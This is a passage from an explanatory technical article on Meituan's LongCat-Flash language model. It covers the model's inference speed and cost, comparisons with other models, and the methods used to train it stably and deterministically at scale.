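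In practice, the team measured about 26 milliseconds per token at this batch size. It attributes the gap to the overhead of many small operations and to communication running below the assumed speed. It also estimates that DeepSeek-V3 reaches about 64% of its theoretical speed, which would mean roughly 47 milliseconds per token. LongCat-Flash may therefore keep its relative advantage, but the team did not run both models on the same system.

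### Measured speed and the price of 70 cents

Meituan measured LongCat-Flash on 128 chips with an average context of 5,000 tokens. The first two columns below are its measurements. The others are calculated from them, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip | Users per chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3,785 | 108 | $0.15 |
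| 68.9 | 2,205 | 32 | $0.25 |
| 100.5 | 804 | 8 | $0.69 |

Meituan's advertised speed of over 100 tokens per second and cost of $0.70 per million output tokens both come from the last row. At that setting, a chip generates 804 × 3,600 ≈ 2.9 million tokens an hour, so at $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.70. Serving each user at a third of the speed costs about a fifth as much.

The team reports no test with the overlap switched off, so it is unclear how much of the top speed comes from SBO. With only eight users per chip, the team's bandwidth formula puts communication at about 59 microseconds per layer. The measured speed implies a total of about 640 microseconds per layer, if each pass yields 1.8 tokens. Most of the delay must therefore come from other sources, such as reading weights, computing attention and fixed delays that the formula leaves out.

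The team compares LongCat-Flash with DeepSeek-V3 using DeepSeek's own figures from early 2025, which are 2,324 tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user on 128 chips, and 1,850 per chip at 20 to 22 per user on 144 chips. LongCat-Flash's slowest setting in the table has higher throughput per chip and higher speed per user than either. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the shortcut because it covers whole systems, and LongCat-Flash also has fewer active parameters and layers.

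The $0.70 covers only the chips that generate the answer, running at a steady load. It excludes the machines that read prompts, capacity left idle when demand is low, and the provider's other expenses and profit. A provider can change the cost greatly by choosing a different speed, even with the same model and hardware, which is why SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* cautions against comparing prices per token on their own.

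OpenRouter's *Meituan* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for model access, gives prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. An agent's input can still cost more than its output. At those rates, reading 10,000 tokens costs $0.002 and writing a 100-token tool call costs $0.00008.

LMSYS also puts the model's theoretical cost at less than half that of comparable models. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* shows a slightly smaller saving, with calculated costs per million output tokens of $0.09 for LongCat-Flash, $0.17 for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.15 for Qwen3-235B.

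### Speed tests by outsiders

Users have recorded speeds not far below Meituan's figure. In June 2026, LMSpeed, a site that collects speed tests from its users, showed an average of 83 tokens per second over 45 tests of Meituan's own service. Speeds for three other providers ranged from 52 to 109, with 5 to 16 tests each. The hardware and the number of simultaneous users are unknown, so these results show the speeds customers received but not Meituan's throughput or cost.

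In the same tests, Meituan's service took an average of 8.7 seconds to return the first token. Meituan says that generating 100 tokens per second keeps a tool call of 30 to 100 tokens under one second, but that counts only generation time. The user also has to wait for the request to reach the server, for any queue, and for the model to process the prompt.

In *LongCat*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, reports measurements only for the much smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite. It measured 99 tokens per second and a wait of about 6 seconds with prompts of 10,000 tokens.

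A hundred tokens per second is no longer exceptional for a large open model. The vLLM team, which develops another open-source inference engine, has since reported up to 230 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek V3.2 in tests by the cloud company DigitalOcean.

### Later models with the shortcut

Meituan has continued to use the design. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 14 shortcut layers, half as many as LongCat-Flash, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) tests a form of attention that needs less computation for long texts, and both models kept their shortcut layers in those tests.

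According to Li, LongCat-2.0 goes further and runs the dense and expert paths fully in parallel on each core of its specialized chips. Meituan also extended its drafting from one step to three. Of the ten representative large models in Li's survey, only the two LongCat models run a dense path alongside the experts in this way.

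## Training the model: stability and infrastructure

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens in under 30 days, using "tens of thousands of accelerators". It reports "no irrecoverable loss spikes". A loss spike is a sudden jump in prediction error. After a bad one, developers may have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeat the training from there.

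By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. That gives 6 × 27 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the run. This estimate is not Meituan's, and it leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. A run of this size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the LongCat team made many of its choices on much smaller models.

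### Settings from a narrower model

Training computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves the weights to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move. Developers have to choose it before training, along with the variance (the spread) of the weights' random starting values.

The LongCat team searched for good values on a model with a hidden size of 768, an eighth of LongCat-Flash's 6,144, and converted them with rules from earlier research:

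| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Table of token vectors at the input | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers and output step | Divided by 8 | Divided by 8 |

Each number that a hidden layer computes is a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries. With eight times as many entries, the sum would have eight times the variance, so the weights' initial variance is divided by eight. The learning rate is also divided by eight because Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, moves every weight by a similar amount however large its gradient is. These moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, so eight times as many would shift it eight times as far. Looking up a token's embedding involves no sum, so the initial variance and learning rate for embeddings stay the same.

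The team says experiments confirmed the method, but it doesn't report their results or say how it judged which settings were best. The measure used can change which settings look best. Yandex's Alice AI Team, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), also used small models to predict settings for a large one. Its ranking of models by loss on held-out training documents had only 42% agreement with their ranking on benchmarks, compared with 94% when it used a selected set of code instead. Switching to better validation data raised the predicted learning rate from 0.00051 to about 0.00082.

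Tests on small models can also miss problems that appear at full size. When Yandex first trained at its predicted learning rate, some activations (the numbers passed between parts of the network) grew out of control and the loss spiked, which had not happened in its smaller models. The team could reproduce the failure in a model with fewer layers, as long as the model kept the full width. Meituan's small model had the full depth but a reduced width, so this kind of failure might not have appeared in it.

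### From 14 layers to 28

The team first trained a 14-layer version of LongCat-Flash on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to initialize the full model. Layer 15 began as a copy of layer 1, layer 16 as a copy of layer 2, and so on. Training continued from the same point in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

The team tried this in a test model with 6 billion active parameters. The loss rose at first, then fell faster than in a model that started from random weights, and ended lower. The team says it saw this pattern consistently but shows only this example.

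Stacking saves very little computation, since tens of billions of tokens are less than half a percent of 20 trillion, so any real benefit has to come from a better starting point. The team conjectures that small models reach useful weights sooner, and that stacking may stop the weights from collapsing into a less varied set. The team also found signs that training the small model for too long makes the large one learn less from each token, but it does not specify a limit.

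### Correcting the scale of attention and experts

Two parts of the architecture produce vectors whose size depends on the model's dimensions, so a design that works in a small model can start out badly balanced in a large one. The team added a correction to each part.

The first is in MLA, which compresses the vector of 6,144 numbers to 1,536 for queries and 512 for keys and values. The short key that encodes position comes directly from the full vector. At the start of training, a vector's variance is proportional to the length of its source, so the position key has 6,144/512 = 12 times the variance of the other keys. Attention adds up the match on content and the match on position, and position would therefore have too much influence. The team multiplies the compressed vectors by:

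α_q = √(6,144/1,536) = 2 for queries

α_kv = √(6,144/512) ≈ 3.5 for keys and values

Multiplying a vector by √12, or about 3.5, multiplies its variance by 12, which removes the difference. In a test model with 1 billion active parameters, the correction lowered the loss.

The second correction is for the experts. Like DeepSeek, Meituan uses many small experts instead of a few large ones. Splitting each expert into m smaller ones, and selecting m times as many, shrinks the layer's output in two ways. The router spreads its scores over m times as many experts, which divides the variance of the weighted sum by about m. Each expert also has an inner width m times smaller, which divides the variance by m again. The variance therefore falls by a factor of about m² in total, and the team multiplies the output by m to restore it.

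The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* does not give m for the final model. If an unsplit expert would have had the same inner width as the dense networks (12,288, against 2,048 for each split expert), then m is 6. The report also includes no experiment on this correction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 11 billion active parameters from the Chinese developer StepFun, offers some support for the general idea, though the team did not test Meituan's formula. StepFun's model combines selected experts with a shared one, and the team found that small models may learn the right balance between the two on their own, but larger models do so less reliably and need an explicit scaling factor.

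### Router stability

The load-balance loss can conflict with the main objective, which pushes the router to pick the best experts for each token. If balancing dominates, the router's weights for different experts become nearly the same. The router then stops distinguishing between tokens, and the extra experts are of little use.

The LongCat team monitors how similar those weights are, and also compares the strength of the two gradients:

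R_g = ‖α∇L_LB‖ / ‖∇L_LM‖

L_LB is the load-balance loss without its coefficient α, and L_LM is the language-modeling loss. Both gradients are taken with respect to the router's average score for each expert. The team recommends choosing α so that R_g stays below a small threshold such as 0.1. It doesn't compare thresholds or name a test model, so 0.1 is best treated as a rule of thumb.

StepFun found that some experts' outputs could shrink to almost nothing even while the router kept sending them a normal number of tokens, so it recommends monitoring the experts' outputs and weights as well as the router. Meituan also monitored weights and activations, but does not say whether it looked for this problem.

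### Extreme activations and the hidden z-loss

During training, a few numbers in a token's vector can become far larger than the rest. The LongCat team found that these extreme activations tend to accompany severe loss spikes. They also cause rounding errors, because the 16-bit number format used in training keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1,000, neighboring values in this format are 4 apart, so adding 1 has no effect.

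To prevent this, the team adds a penalty called the hidden z-loss to the training objective:

L_Z = (λ/T) × Σₜ (log Σᵢ exp(|zₜⁱ|))²

Here zₜⁱ is the i-th number in token t's vector after the last layer, before the final normalization. T is the number of tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty falls almost entirely on extreme values, because the logarithm of the sum of exponentials is close to the largest absolute value when one number is much larger than the others. The squared term is about 94 if all 6,144 numbers have a size of 1, but about a million if one of them grows to 1,000.

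The team tested the hidden z-loss on a "small model" of unstated size, with settings that were poor either on purpose or by accident. Without the penalty, the size of the last layer's output was unstable. Adding the penalty with a very small coefficient λ kept it steady and did not worsen the training loss.

Yandex has since tested a similar penalty on a much larger model, with 80 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active. Its version applies to the output of every expert layer, not just the last layer, and omits the absolute value, so it acts only on large positive numbers. It stopped the runaway growth and the loss spike that followed, with no observed loss of benchmark performance. Two routing changes had failed to stop them, and a hard cutoff on activations had lowered benchmark scores. The results are good evidence for this type of penalty, but not for applying it only after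 the last layer.

StepFun's results suggest why the location could matter. In its model, the outputs of one or two experts in the deepest layers grew explosively while the other experts and the training loss looked normal. Limiting activations inside the experts solved the problem. A penalty on the final output would affect such an expert only indirectly, through what the expert adds to the token's vector. The LongCat team mentions inputs as large as a million in some layers when it explains how it rounded the weights for inference, but does not make clear whether it saw them in LongCat-Flash or in earlier models.

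### Adam's epsilon

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient, m, by a measure of that gradient's typical size, √v:

update = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

This division makes weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. The constant ε (epsilon) prevents division by zero, and developers often leave it at a standard value, but it shrinks updates too much when gradients are very small. If √v and ε are both 10⁻⁸, the update is half as large as it should be, and weights with even smaller gradients hardly move.

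Larger models tend to have smaller gradients, partly because they start from smaller weights and train on larger batches. In models from 390,000 to 400 million parameters, the LongCat team found that the loss worsened quickly once Adam's ε came close to the typical size of the gradients. Once ε was well below that level, reducing it further made almost no difference. The team chose 10⁻¹⁶ for LongCat-Flash. The largest test model was about 1,400 times smaller than the final one, but the extrapolation is fairly safe because setting ε too low appears to do no harm.

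### How stable was the full run?

Meituan published no loss curve for the full training run, so outsiders can't check how many spikes it had. The phrase "no irrecoverable loss spikes" allows for any number of spikes that the model recovered from, and perhaps for some that required a return to an earlier checkpoint. Meituan makes a stronger claim about LongCat-2.0, that its pre-training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and needed no rollbacks.

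StepFun, by comparison, plots the unsmoothed loss for every step of its main training run except the very beginning, and the curve has one isolated spike. Even such a curve does not fully prove stability, because StepFun had runaway experts that did not show up in the loss.

The LongCat team also did not train the full model with any of its stability measures switched off, so the run shows that the measures were compatible with successful training at this scale, but not which ones were necessary.

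### Identical reruns and faulty chips

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A chip adds many numbers in parallel, and in the fastest routines the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Running the same training step twice therefore gives slightly different results, even on perfect hardware.

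The LongCat team rewrote its routines to perform operations in a fixed order, which made the computation deterministic. Repeating any training step then gave the same loss, down to the last bit. This makes debugging easier and helps expose silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. With deterministic routines, healthy chips always give identical results, so any difference between two runs of the same calculation points to a fault.

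During training, the chips periodically repeated the gradient calculation for attention and compared the results to detect faults. The team chose this calculation after finding that it was the most sensitive to faults. Checking more often catches more faults but uses more computing time.

A chip that makes the same mistake twice would pass this test. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers address this problem. They replay suspicious steps on all the chips in a machine and look for a chip whose results differ from the others. When used to screen machines before training, this check caught more than twice as much corruption as the chip vendor's tool. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developer Poolside also found such comparisons important, and that they exposed software bugs as well as defective chips. The LongCat team does not say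 how many faulty chips its check found.

Determinism usually slows training. The team's deterministic routine for attention gradients ran at 0.95 times the speed of the non-deterministic version and 1.6 times the speed of the previous deterministic one. Another routine adds up gradients from scattered locations, and its standard deterministic version was up to 50 times slower than the non-deterministic one. The team redesigned it to match the non-deterministic version's speed.

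### Small errors and benchmark scores

A deterministic routine can give the same inaccurate answer every time, so the team compared the chips' results with more precise calculations on an ordinary processor. It measured errors in units of the gap between neighboring numbers in the 16-bit format. For one matrix multiplication, one implementation was off by as much as 82,046 units and another by at most 9.

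These differences are hard to judge from the loss. The team found the benchmark gaps mentioned earlier, of more than five points between runs with almost equal losses, when it compared different implementations of the same operations. The team does not name the benchmarks or the models, and it describes predicting the effect of such errors with little compute as an open problem.

Later work supports part of this. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model partway through training, then continued training both the original and the altered model on the same data. At a sensitive point in training, the change altered 36% of the model's top next-token predictions after 200 steps, with almost no effect on the loss. It also changed 28 answers on a test of 200 common-sense questions.

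However, the model's accuracy on those questions was 56.0% in both cases because the gains and losses canceled out. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy changed by less than 0.75 points. If each of the 28 changed answers had been equally likely to become right or wrong, the score would typically have moved by about 2.6 points, so chance could explain part of a five-point shift on a small benchmark. But Liu and colleagues changed the weights only once, while an inaccurate routine adds new errors at every step.

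### Layout and lost time

The team arranged the chips in groups of 32. Each group divides the experts in its layers among its chips, so each chip holds 16 FFN experts per layer. For attention, eight chips share the tokens of each text. Different groups hold different layers, and several copies of this whole arrangement process different data at the same time. The shortcut connection lets much of the communication within each group happen during computation.

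Splitting a model's layers across groups of chips can leave some chips waiting for others and make some store much more data than others. Meituan used a schedule that balances memory use, with a peak below 60 gigabytes per chip, and in theory eliminates idle time.

Hardware also fails during a month of training. The team reports 98.48% availability, the share of time that contributed to the final model. Over 30 days, the remaining 1.52% is about 11 hours. There were 20 faults, so the average loss was about 33 minutes per fault, and the system handled all of them without human help.

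Restarting took less than ten minutes, so most of the lost time was probably spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. An average of 23 minutes of lost work would fit a checkpoint about every 45 minutes. Saving a checkpoint interrupted training for only two to four seconds.

Twenty faults is very few for a cluster of this size. With 20,000 chips, it would be one fault per chip every 82 years. The team does not define a fault and may have counted only those that stopped the whole run.

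### The unnamed training chips

Meituan says it used Nvidia H800 chips for inference, but calls the training chips only "accelerators". It has been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023 and later trained LongCat-2.0 on them, so it may not have trained LongCat-Flash on Nvidia chips either.

The evidence about which chips trained LongCat-Flash is indirect and inconclusive. The memory peak of less than 60 gigabytes would fit on a chip with 64 gigabytes of memory, but also on an H800 with 80. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, notes that people have identified LongCat-2.0's chips as Huawei's partly from their 200-gigabit-per-second links, though neither company has confirmed this. LongCat-Flash's training chips had links of the same speed, but so did the 4,096 H800s that StepFun used.

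The amount of computation is another clue. Spread over 30 days and 20,000 chips, 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations is about 62 trillion per second per chip. The LongCat team cites up to 660 trillion for a well-optimized attention routine on an H800. That tenfold gap is large, even though no training run sustains the speed of its best routine. Slower chips could help explain it, but so could inefficient use of fast chips or a run that used only part of the cluster for some of the month.
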